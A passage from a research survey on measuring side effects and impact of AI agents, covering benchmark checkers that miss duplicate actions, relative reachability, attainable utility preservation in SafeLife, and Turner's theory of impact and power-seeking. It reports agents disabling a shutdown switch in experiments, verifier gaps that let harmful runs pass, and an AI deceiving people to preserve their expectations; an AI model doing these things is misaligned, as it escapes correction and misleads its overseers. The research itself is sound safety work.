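The vase has no such path. The robot's choice of route affects both the vase and the arrival time, but only the arrival time affects the reward, so the robot has no incentive to control the vase and will break it anyway. The first half of the path matters for measuring impact, because the agent might change any variable downstream of its decision. A designer can penalise changes to the downstream variables that people care about, but each penalty adds an arrow from the variable to the agent's utility and so can create a control incentive where there was none. That incentive could lead the agent to protect the vase, but also to forcibly hold variables steady,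 as Yudkowsky warned.

The result depends on who draws the diagram. *Agent Incentives* (2021) compares two diagrams of the same situation, in which a variable affects the agent's utility. One diagram includes an arrow for that effect and correctly implies that the agent has an incentive to control the variable. The other omits the arrow and misses the incentive, although it meets an older standard for a well-formed diagram. A diagram also can't show an incentive to control a variable that it leaves out.

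### Checking what an agent changed in software

When language-model agents send payments, edit records or fill in forms, a program can read the results from a database. Several benchmarks grade agents by comparing the stored state before and after a task. AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, runs tests on the changes in its databases. Agent-Diff, a benchmark for business software, applies a closed-world rule, which counts any change other than the expected ones against the agent. The starting state is a suitable baseline here because nobody else is using the simulated apps.

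*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests whether such checks notice when an agent does its task but also changes something else. Software engineers call what a program must bring about its *postcondition* and what it must leave alone its *frame condition*. Leaving the vase intact is part of the frame condition. Abrich took each benchmark's own correct solution, introduced one error by hand, ran the edited version through the benchmark's normal actions and inspected the resulting data separately. A checker failed the test if it passed a run that the inspection had shown to be wrong.

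One AppWorld task is to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich's edited run repeated the last one, so one coworker got two, and AppWorld's tests still passed it. The tests check which tables changed and whether the older requests are intact, and they match each new request to an expected share by its receiver. Two requests to the same person both match that person's share, and no test counts the requests. The tests in effect coarse-grain the database, putting the states with three and four requests in the same macrostate.

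Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks (three variants of each of 16 templates), and the tests passed 39 of the edited runs. In 33 of these, the repeated call didn't increase the database's count of changes, so passing them wasn't evidence of a fault in the tests. The other six passes were real errors, in all three variants of the dinner task and of a task that adds songs to a queue. One extra test per template, which counted the new records, rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs. Abrich also applied the stricter tests to 13 earlier runs by language-model agents that had passed the original ones. The stricter tests accepted all 13, including one in which the agent had started playing music without being asked, because counting songs in the queue doesn't show whether the player is on.

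WorkArena, a set of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, includes a check for unrequested changes. A script in the web page monitors the form fields that the task doesn't mention and sets a flag if one of them changes. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the checker reads it. When the checker ran once after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Another 48 planned comparisons produced no usable result.

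Running the checker after every field entry helped only partly. It caught all 12 runs that filled in the extra field first and all four that chose from an extra drop-down menu last. It missed all eight that filled in an extra text field, or a field linking to another record, just before submitting. Abrich attributes these misses to the browser reporting a change to such a field only when the cursor leaves it, which in those runs happened at submission. A modified checker that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs in this test and accepted all 12 correct ones.

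AppWorld's tests failed because they lacked a variable, the number of new records, while WorkArena had the right variable but lost its value. Both checkers did much better on the postcondition. They rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the other nine were harmless because the form already contained the right value by default. This contrast may partly come from the method, because Abrich wrote the errors after reading the checkers' code. The numbers don't measure how often real agents make these mistakes, and Abrich founded a company that develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions. However, the paper also summarises a separate preprint by Sun (2026), who altered correct final states in three benchmarks. The benchmarks' checkers rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all collateral changes.

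These gaps can affect training as well as grading. Abrich identifies three published methods that include the dinner task in training and reward the agent according to AppWorld's tests. A duplicate request would earn the full reward under all three, so training would neither encourage nor correct it. Abrich did not train an agent to test whether duplicates become more common.

### Labelling tools by their effects

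Designers can also describe an effect in advance by labelling the tool that produces it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside software, lets a provider mark a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent (calling it twice has the same effect as calling it once). These labels are a very short list of variables that the provider fills in before the agent acts. They are advisory and not guaranteed to be accurate. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, cite a census of 98,291 tools which found that such labels are common but too coarse to show what a call does.

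Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office and shop whose tools have more detailed labels. The labels show whether a tool computes something without touching any data, reads data, makes a change that can be corrected later, or makes a change that can't be undone. They also show whether the tool is idempotent and which records it reads and writes. A program can then replay an agent's calls and check them against general rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before doing anything irreversible, must look at a record before changing it, and must not repeat a change that isn't idempotent. The last rule would catch the second payment request without a test written for that task, if the tool was labelled correctly. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study by Li (2026) in which leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of cases where they couldn't tell whether the first attempt had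 worked.

A correct label is useful only if the agent acts on it. The small language models that Kovalenko and Redchych trained learned to ask for confirmation before using the destructive tools in their training data, but often failed to ask before using unfamiliar ones. The models had apparently associated the habit with the tools' names. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

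### Where the record ends

Short lists are most reliable in closed software, where the system records its whole state and only the agent changes it. Designers there can also compare the entire final state with the expected one, as Abrich suggests, and fail the run for any difference no one has exempted. They would still have to list the fields that may vary, such as timestamps, and allow for tasks with several correct outcomes. But forgetting a field would usually cause a false alarm, which is easier to notice than a change the checker doesn't cover.

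Outside such systems, the reversed default covers only what someone has recorded. Kovalenko and Redchych classify sending an email as irreversible because the recipients have read it, although the only change in the mailbox is one more message. Comparing the mailbox before and after would show the same change for a harmless email and a ruinous one. For physical robots, even naming the variables is hard, partly because people use the same robot in many different places, as *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) points out.

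Using the state before the agent acted as the baseline can also cause errors in software that many people use at once. If a colleague edits a customer's record while an agent is working on it, a before-and-after comparison counts the colleague's edit as the agent's. A log of who made each change would separate the two edits, but it would not show whether the colleague made theirs because of something the agent did.

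## Measuring impact in the agent's learned representation

With most lists of variables, an agent isn't penalized for harming something the designers left out. The office robot's owner may never think of the cat, and AppWorld's tests had no variable for the number of payment requests. If designers take the variables from the agent instead, nobody has to foresee the harm. Krakovna and colleagues accept that predefined features can be enough in a narrow set of environments, but point out that they need a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale to more complex and varied environments. An agent that does useful work in a complicated environment must already have some internal description of it, and designers could compute the impact score over that description.

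In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Krakovna suggested that designers could build an impact measure from the features an agent learns, though she had not tried it. For example, a household robot that learns to handle objects would probably come to represent them separately somewhere in the upper layers of its neural network. She hoped that these features would ignore the positions of molecules but keep what people care about, because people had set the tasks from which the robot learned.

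Researchers have tested a less direct method that measures how much an action changes what the agent could do next, using whatever description of the world the agent has.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Relative reachability, the deviation measure in the example with the shards, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. Krakovna and colleagues define that ability as

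$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$ if it follows the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. At 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, a state a hundred steps away has about 0.37, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. A vase that the agent could mend in a hundred steps therefore counts as partly lost. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, only the chance of ever getting there matters, and a mendable vase costs nothing.

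In one of their gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it later. The agent can't restore the starting position on either route, because it ends up on the far side of the box. A penalty for making the starting state unreachable is therefore the same on both routes, and agents with that penalty took the shorter one. Agents with a relative reachability penalty took the longer one without being told about corners, because a box in the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

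The exact measure needs a value for every pair of states, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states. Twenty yes/no facts give about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues write that the exact form is not tractable in anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggest using a set of representative states. A person or a learned model then has to choose those states, which poses a problem similar to choosing the variables.

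### Attainable utility under random rewards

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the reachable states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can have nothing to do with the task. For each function $R_i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could collect under $R_i$, with later reward counting for less, if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and afterwards did whatever was best for $R_i$. This is the attainable utility after the action. The penalty adds up how far each attainable utility differs from its value after one step of doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

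$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \beta\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) divides its penalty by a scaling term so that multiplying an auxiliary reward by a thousand doesn't make the agent a thousand times more cautious. Relative reachability is roughly the special case of AUP in which each auxiliary function rewards a single state.

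A world with only two states, vase intact and vase broken, shows why random functions can work. Nobody can mend the vase, and reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. Suppose two functions drawn at random pay these amounts per step:

| Function | Pays if intact | Pays if broken | Attainable after doing nothing | Attainable after breaking the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
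| Second | 0.2 | 0.7 | 6.05 | 6.5 | 0.45 |

Breaking the vase has a penalty of 4.95, or about 0.33 after the division, and leaving it alone has none. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the function that favours an intact vase. Under the other function, an agent that does nothing now can still break the vase a step later, so it loses little by waiting. A random function favours the intact vase half the time, and at least one of five random functions does so in 31 cases out of 32.

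In the 2019 experiments, each auxiliary function assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state of a gridworld. The default was 30 functions, but five were enough in a world with a crate and a corner. The hope, as Turner (2022) describes it in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, is that an agent that can still pursue random goals can probably still pursue the right one.

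The penalty counts gains as well as losses. If an agent predicts that its operators will shut it down, hiding from them would raise its attainable utility, and a measure of losses alone would not penalize that. Counting gains doesn't fully solve the problem, because some effects are delayed. Suppose a switch will shut the agent off unless the agent disables it within two steps, and the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once keeps the agent on forever, which is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1 instead of 250, and in the experiments the agents that learned this one-step comparison by trial and error did disable the switch. Turner and colleagues suggest using a model of the world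 to look several steps ahead before comparing.

The baseline causes a separate problem, which would remain whatever variables the designers used. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. From then on, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so closing it counts as an impact. She had earlier recommended the stepwise baseline, but said she no longer thought it was the right choice.

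No one listed any side effects in these gridworlds, but the simulator supplied a complete list of states, a few dozen in each world. The agent therefore did not have to learn a representation.

### One number learned from images

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*. SafeLife is a grid game that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and other cells don't change. The agent moves around the grid and creates or destroys adjacent cells. In some levels it earns points for filling blue squares with living cells, and in others for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns often stand in the way, and disturbing them doesn't affect the agent's reward. Some levels also contain spawners, which randomly produce yellow cells. Wainwright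 and Eckersley expected reachability measures to work poorly in those levels, because nearly every state the agent visits is new.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) adapted AUP to this game, which they say has billions of states. If each state had its own random reward, a neural network would have no pattern to learn. They needed an arbitrary reward that still varied in a regular way with what the agent saw, and they produced one in four steps.

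1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps through a set of eight levels and stores images of what it sees, shrunk and reduced to brightness.
2. An autoencoder trains on these images. It consists of an encoder, which squeezes each image into a few numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the image from them. In the main experiments the encoder could use only one number.
3. That number becomes the auxiliary reward. For the next million steps, the agent learns to make it as large as possible, ignoring the game's own task, while a network learns the attainable utility $Q$ of each action.
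4. Turner and colleagues then freeze that network and train a new agent for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus $\beta\,|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)|$. They raise $\beta$ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a large penalty too early stands still and never learns the task.

The penalty depends on how much an action changes the amount the agent could collect in future, not on how much the number itself changes. When the agent walks past a tree, the image and the number both change, but the amount it could collect hardly changes if it can walk back. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent is certain to be able to get from one state to another and back in at most $k$ steps each way, then for any reward between 0 and 1 the attainable utility of the two states differs by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. With their discount factor of 0.97, the limit is 1 when $k$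 is 1, about 8.8 when $k$ is 10, and about 33 for a change that the agent can never reverse. In theory, then, the penalty is small for moving a crate that the agent can put back, and can be large for destroying a pattern.

People still determined part of the description, because Turner and colleagues shrank the images and reduced them to brightness before passing them to the autoencoder. This discarded some detail, so the autoencoder couldn't distinguish two colours of equal brightness. The researchers didn't choose what the single number would represent, and they don't know what it represents.

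### Four SafeLife tasks

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with three others that used the same learning algorithm, PPO. The first had no penalty. The second had an AUP penalty without an autoencoder. Its auxiliary reward was a random projection, a weighted sum of the shrunken image's pixels with random weights. The third was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells had moved from where they would have been without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

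In the table, "damage" means side effects on the green cells, and each percentage is a share of what the agent without a penalty caused or earned.

| Task | AUP with autoencoder: damage | AUP with autoencoder: reward | AUP with random projection | Penalty on raw cell changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 27.8% | higher than with no penalty | slightly less damage than with no penalty, less reward than with the autoencoder | little damage, less reward than with the autoencoder |
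| Remove red patterns | about 75% | about the same as with no penalty | about the same as with no penalty on both | much less damage than with the autoencoder, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower than with no penalty | slightly worse than the autoencoder on both | less damage than with the autoencoder, less reward |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% | 52% of the damage, same reward as with the autoencoder | usually no reward at all |

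The autoencoder version reduced damage on every task. It lost reward on only one, where it also took about 780 steps per level, compared with 472 for the agent with no penalty. Turner and colleagues also trained an agent with no penalty using a different algorithm, DQN. This agent eventually earned more than the AUP agent on the easy building task but did very badly once there were spawners.

The removal task had the weakest result, a reduction of only a quarter. The task is to destroy patterns, and the auxiliary reward was learned without any information about which patterns people wanted gone. That may explain the small reduction, although the experiments don't test this.

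The random projection makes it harder to credit the learned representation with the gains. In the levels with spawners, which are least like a small gridworld, it reduced damage by about half and earned as much reward as the autoencoder. It was clearly worse on the easy building task. So the autoencoder helped, but on one of the four tasks much of the benefit came from the form of the penalty, which worked even when applied to an arbitrary combination of pixels.

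The sample was also small. Turner and colleagues generally trained agents on four random sets of eight levels for each task and tested them on the same levels. They tuned their settings only on the easy building task, where AUP did best. Their additional data suggest that the results depend on which levels the agent gets.

### Counting raw cells

The penalty on raw cell changes is fully specified in terms of the game's own variables. It treats every cell alike, like the measure in the vase example that counted the air. In two of the three tasks without spawners it caused less damage than AUP, and in the third both did well. Nothing moves in those levels unless the agent moves it, so the number of changed cells closely tracks the number of disturbed green ones. The penalty also applies to harmless changes, such as pushing a crate that the agent could push back, which is probably why the agent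 earned less reward.

The method fails when there are spawners, because new cells keep appearing and the agent is penalized for them. Wainwright and Eckersley had already found the same problem with a similar penalty. In their removal task with spawners, a moderate penalty raised the score for damage to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, compared with about 0.1 for a board that no agent had touched. The agents had an incentive to destroy the spawners because that kept the board closer to its starting state. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a mild penalty cut the share of levels it completed from 64% to 6.7% and did not reduce the damage to green cells.

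This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the variables, because the two methods also use different baselines. The raw penalty compares the board with its starting state, while AUP compares each action with one step of doing nothing. Under AUP's baseline, cells that a spawner produces whether or not the agent acts would add nothing to the penalty, even if it counted raw cells. Turner and colleagues did not test a raw count with that baseline, so the failure with spawners may have little to do with the choice between specified and learned variables.

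### More dimensions and more rewards

If AUP works because the autoencoder captures what is in the scene, a richer encoding should help. Turner and colleagues varied four settings on the easy building task: the size of the encoding (1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers), the number of auxiliary reward functions (1, 2, 4 or 8), the number of training levels, and the final size of $\beta$. When the encoding had more than one number, each auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of those numbers.

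For most numbers of training levels, damage went up as the encoding got larger. Turner and colleagues have evidence that rewards based on larger encodings are harder to learn, which would leave the network with poor estimates of $Q$. With an encoding of one number, the agent's reward fell as the number of levels grew, and they speculate that a single number can't describe that many different boards. An encoding of 16 numbers looked promising when every episode took place in a new level, because the agent did much less damage than one without a penalty and earned no less reward. The best size probably depends on how varied the world is, but it's hard to say in what way because the sweep included only one task.

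The effect of the number of auxiliary functions is more puzzling. In the 2019 gridworlds, adding functions reduced side effects without hurting task performance. In SafeLife, one function worked well and more than two worked poorly. The two-state vase argument implies the opposite of the SafeLife result, because each extra random function adds a chance that at least one rewards leaving things intact. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility under a wide range of reward functions. That could explain why one function is enough, but not why more than two work poorly. The researchers list this as an open question, along with why an encoding of one number provides a reward that an agent can learn.

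The researchers were also surprised that AUP sometimes earned more reward than an agent with no penalty, and learned faster. They think the penalty may act as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides an agent towards good behaviour before it has found the real reward. Someone who knows the task normally has to design such a signal, but this one came from an autoencoder that was never given a task. If so, AUP agents could be doing less damage partly because they play better and make fewer mistakes.

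The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the main comparison, the AUP agent caused 27.8% as much damage as the unpenalised agent on the easy building task. In the sweep, with the same task and settings but different random sets of levels, it caused just over half as much damage and earned 98% of the reward. Raising the final $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

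### Green cells as the test

The percentages above depend on a human-chosen variable, the green cells that SafeLife's designers decided should stay as they are. Wainwright and Eckersley insist on keeping this variable out of training, and write that it would be cheating to penalise an agent explicitly for touching green cells. AUP follows that rule. But people still used the green cells to compare settings in the sweep, and without a variable like this they could not have told that one auxiliary function was better than eight.

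The test also measures only changes in its chosen variable. If an agent pushes a crate across the board and leaves it there, the score stays the same because crates aren't green. AUP would also penalize this very little, since the agent could push the crate back. Both would largely miss a change that matters to someone who wanted the crate left where it was.

Krakovna doubts that a measure can be both neutral about human values and useful. On AXRP she described Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but somebody does if it is special in some way, so the measure needs information about people's preferences to tell the two cases apart. She thought this information could enter through the choice of representation or through weights on the options the agent should keep.

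In another SafeLife study, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained one agent purely to minimise the human-designed side-effect signal that the game provides at each step. They then trained a second agent on the task and penalised it whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the first. A safe agent trained in static levels with red cells to remove could also guide an agent that was building patterns among random cells. The guided agent did about as well as one trained directly with the game's side-effect penalty. Agents whose safe partner had trained on the same task finished the levels faster and scored slightly higher. The safe agent learned to avoid side effects that people had already defined, so it did not have to work out what should count as one.

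### Since 2021

In 2021 Krakovna called SafeLife the most complex environment in which anyone had tested impact measures. She wanted to see a simulated robot cross a more realistic room containing vases while seeing only part of the room at a time. As of October 2026, no one seems to have tested a learned-representation penalty in that kind of room, in a large learned world model, or on language-model agents, although a small study would be easy to miss. The SafeLife results are six years old and come from networks that are tiny by current standards, so they may not carry over to the agents that companies now use.

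*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require observable states, whereas advanced agents work in open-ended settings that cannot be fully observed. The nearest recent work keeps part of the AUP idea but drops the learned variables or the penalty. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), an agent estimates the value of states in imagined situations and is penalized for negative effects measured against a stepwise inaction baseline. This resembles AUP but uses imagined situations instead of random rewards. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use an AUP-like penalty with language-model agents, but compute it from scores that designers choose.

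Two other tests with language models start from a harm that people have defined exactly, for the agent or at least for the grader. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) concerns agents that do each other favours, some of which hurt a team that isn't present. A penalty for harmful favours reduced harm among the requests set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether a model will give something up to avoid killing animals, and finds that every model tested drives over wild animals more often than farm animals.

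*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) goes furthest in doing without human goals. It uses records of an agent's behaviour to estimate empowerment, which measures how much control the agent's actions give it over what happens next. The method is meant to evaluate capability, not to penalise side effects. Krakovna and colleagues had already explained why a penalty for losing empowerment would miss some damage. If an agent replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, it might have just as much control as before, so it would not be penalised for destroying the sushi.

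Nobody seems to have repeated the SafeLife method on a larger scale, and one reason may be how much training it needs before the penalty begins. For the first 1.1 million steps, the agent moved at random and then learned to maximize an arbitrary reward, with no penalty for side effects. In a simulator this added a couple of hours of computing, but a robot in a real office would have done a lot of damage over that many steps. Turner and colleagues warn that even with the penalty in place, an agent can still make damaging mistakes while it trains.

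## The view that impact is not about world variables

Attainable utility preservation scores what an agent could still achieve instead of counting what has changed around it. Turner draws a more general conclusion from this in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, posted under his forum username (TurnTrout, 2019). He argues that people who ask which variables an impact measure should cover have misunderstood what impact is, so neither a human-written list of variables nor one learned by a network can capture it.

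### Impact as a change in what someone can attain

Turner's own whitelisting method treated impact as a change in the identity of objects, such as a vase becoming shards. He later listed cases that this rule gets wrong, including losing your keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical test and losing your sight. All of these matter a great deal to the person, but no object in them turns into something else. He also describes the opposite case, in which something jumbles stars that nobody could ever reach. This changes the state of the universe enormously but makes no difference to anyone.

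Turner argues that people set out to ask how big a deal an event is but end up asking how different the world is before and after it. He proposes attainable utility theory, in which an event has impact on an agent to the extent that it changes the agent's ability to get what it wants. Someone who loses their sight owns the same things as before but can do less with them. Impact also depends on the agent. Turner imagines creatures called Pebblehoarders, who care about pebbles as much as people care about suffering. Scattering a heap of pebbles would be a disaster for them but would matter little to us.

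Readers tested the idea in the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner's preceding post. One described a taxi driver who hears the customer's address. The address determines everything the driver does next, but it doesn't change how well the driver can do if all destinations are equally good. Turner accepted that his theory assigns no impact here, and said the driver has simply learned something. Another reader imagined an alien planet, long ago and out of reach, whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out by the reader's own morality. That reader still felt it was a big deal to learn that something had vaporised the planet, and concluded that the feeling of impact is only a proxy for what people can attain. Turner said it didn't feel like a big deal to him, and that his idea had made sense to the 20 or so people he had shown it to, but that minds differ.

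A third reader struggled to see the claim as more than a tautology. Turner agreed that it is one, but said it was still worth stating because almost nobody writing about impact had acknowledged that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want. That seems a fair defence of a definition. But if the claim is true by definition, neither the alien planet example nor introspective reports from 20 people can be evidence for or against it.

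### The bonus and the crisis

The argument against world variables is a dilemma. If a person's sense of impact depended directly on the details of the world's state, that dependence would either change or stay the same when the person's ontology changed.

Turner argues that if impact were about world variables, confusion about what things are made of should cause confusion about what matters. He asks readers to imagine that they have no idea what anything is made of, but can still go about their day, and then receive a $20,000 bonus. He predicts that the bonus would feel just as big as it would otherwise.

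If impact were about the state of the world, a change of ontology shouldn't disturb a person's sense of impact while the world stayed the same. But people sometimes have what Turner calls an ontological crisis, when a new picture of the world seems to leave no room for the things they value. In his example, someone reads a physics textbook and concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner had such a crisis himself about two years before he wrote the post, and vividly remembered being unsure what was a big deal. His sense of impact returned to normal when the crisis ended.

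Attainable utility theory explains both cases. Learning about quarks rarely affects whether people can get what they want, so the bonus feels the same. During a crisis, people no longer know whether anything is worth getting, so they can't judge how much an event helps or hinders them. Their sense of impact becomes very uncertain, whereas a theory with a fixed ontology predicts no effect. Turner adds that if you ask why preserving an object or access to some state matters, the answer always depends on what it means to someone. He therefore sees no reason to include the object in the definition of impact.

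He does accept that the world matters in two ways. First, something physical has to change before anyone can feel an impact, much as a calculator's output depends on its physical state although the sum isn't about that state. Second, a person's ontology has to be able to represent what they care about, which rules out treating the whole world as a single state.

The dilemma rules out less than Turner suggests. In both versions of the bonus story, the person knows they have more money. A measure over quarks would fail the test, but one that included "savings" would give the same answer before and after the physics lesson. In the crisis, someone who values love and now doubts that it exists can't say whether an event changed the amount of love in the world, so they would be uncertain even if impact were a change in love itself. The two cases show that the variables must be ones people care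 about. The lost keys are better evidence that impact concerns what people can do, although a long enough list of variables might include "can open the front door".

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI safety, suggested in the comments on Turner's post how people recover from such a crisis. He thinks people form concepts by grouping situations that are alike for the purpose of meeting their needs. For example, American law used to hold that a landowner owned everything above the land to an indefinite height, which caused no trouble until there were aeroplanes. Congress then made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. In Sotala's account, people revised the concept of owning land in light of their other values. Turner liked the idea but couldn't see how people could judge a new worldview by whether it fulfils their values while those values seem undefined. Sotala replied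 that the deepest values are probably feelings, such as feeling loved or safe, and that most crises don't affect how the mind produces them.

### Variables in a person's model

If the deepest values are feelings, an AI could protect them by deceiving people. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, found a more general version of this problem. A person's utility depends on variables in their model of the world, and these variables need not correspond to anything real. For instance, someone who believes in ghosts may care whether the ghosts are happy. An AI can't preserve this person's real ability to make ghosts happy, because there are no ghosts. But by keeping the person deceived, it can preserve how much ghostly happiness they expect to be able to bring about.

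Turner agreed and added an example. A person is about to drive off a cliff. If they keep thinking, they will realise this and lower their estimate of what they can attain, so an AI that protects the estimate would distract them. He conceded that the definitions were not yet good enough to use as an AI's explicit objective.

Attainable utility theory still depends on variables, but they come from the affected agent's own model of the world. Another commenter pointed out that, to compute its impact on people in this sense, an AI would need a detailed understanding of their values and of how they divide up the world. Turner answered that the theory only describes why people find things impactful, and that designers don't have to build an AI that computes impact this way.

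### Any goal at all

Turner had already proposed a measure that avoids human values. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018), he writes that "Impact isn't about a list of variables". He wanted the measure to be objective and independent of ontology, so that describing the same behaviour in different terms would give roughly the same score. He later stopped endorsing his full list of requirements as a way of grading impact measures.

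The 2018 measure uses the agent's own record of what it did and what it observed, which Turner calls an action-observation history. A utility function here is any computable rule that gives each history a score between 0 and 1. For each function $u$, the attainable utility of an action $a$ after the history $h$ is

$$Q_u(h, a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{the next } m \text{ steps of the history}) \mid h, a, \pi\big]$$

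This is the attainable utility from the gridworld experiments, except that $u$ scores histories instead of states. The penalty again compares these values with those after doing nothing, but it is a weighted sum over all computable functions instead of a small set. In principle, people then don't have to choose the functions, and they can run the agent on an ordinary predictive model with no list of objects. Turner admits that nobody can compute this penalty in practice, and that near-term agents would need functions related to their surroundings.

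The measure uses the agent's attainable utility as a stand-in for ours. Turner defines power as a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals, and suspects that power is a kind of common currency for them. If an agent seizes a power station, it can do better under most utility functions, including ones that have nothing to do with electricity. If it turns the planet into paperclips, it uses up energy it could have used for almost any other goal. Turner therefore expected a random set of utility functions to be enough for an advanced agent. He thought that even a single function that gives a score of 1 for as long as nobody has switched the agent off might work. Similarly, a chess program that gives positions random values still plays better when it searches further ahead, apparently because it tends towards positions where it has more moves.

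Turner and his co-authors later proved a version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Using a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, they show that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy under most reward functions gains power, meaning it leaves the agent many options. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. The same problem could affect a penalty. If one option gives an agent more money and another gives it more influence, there may be no fact about which gives more power, and the scores would depend on which functions the designers used.

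### Air molecules

In an online exchange with Turner, Krakovna said her most serious concern about impact measures was that irrelevant factors would dominate them. If designers draw reward functions at random over detailed states of the world, most of the differences between states will be in heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules, so the functions will mostly reward particular arrangements of air. Air would then affect the score through the reward functions, even without the simple count of changes that it distorted in the example of the robot and the vase. An agent that couldn't perceive air molecules would treat states that differ only in those molecules alike, as people do. But Krakovna pointed out that people can fail to perceive things that matter, such as poisonous gas, so designers may not want to restrict the agent's senses to human ones.

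Turner replied that his proposal for the real world doesn't reward states, so a different arrangement of air molecules would not by itself change the agent's behaviour. He gave the example of an agent that paints part of a wall yellow and can't remove the paint. If a random function gives yellow pixels in the agent's camera image a low score, the agent can look at another part of the room, so its attainable utility hardly changes. Relative reachability would treat the painted wall as a large loss because the agent can no longer reach any state where the wall is unpainted. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the two methods were more alike than Turner claimed. He said relative reachability could get the same benefit if designers computed it over features, so that it too responded only to some aspects of the state.

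Krakovna asked whether Turner meant that the penalty was the same in every state. Shah explained that it does depend on the state, since an agent that had taken over the world would have far more attainable utility. But he thought people could describe the penalty's main effects without referring to states. It discourages an agent from acquiring power and from changing the world irreversibly.

Turner later identified a different problem with scoring histories. Suppose the agent can walk into a dark closet that locks behind it, and that it has ten steps left with two possible actions at each. Outside the closet, every sequence of actions produces a different series of images, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible series. Inside, the only possible series is complete darkness. If each series gets an independent random score between 0 and 1, the best of 1,024 scores averages about 0.999 and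 a single score averages 0.5, so walking into the closet changes the agent's attainable utility by about 0.5.

Now suppose the functions score actions as well as images. In the closet, the agent can still choose between two actions at every step, even though they have no effect, so there are 1,024 possible histories inside the closet and 1,024 outside. The best score averages about 0.999 in both cases. The agent has lost all control over what it sees, but the measured change is about 0.001.

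Turner found that, in general, goals in a predictable environment like this one have no overall tendency to favour power when functions score action-observation histories, but a very strong tendency when they score only observations. He also agreed with a critic that the tendency disappears from his state-based theorems if the state contains a complete log of the agent's actions. The functions in the 2018 proposal are not independent random scores, but Turner has said that giving more weight to simple functions would change the numbers, not the overall conclusion. The 2018 measure would still register shutdown, because it gives a shut-down agent a score of 0 under every function.

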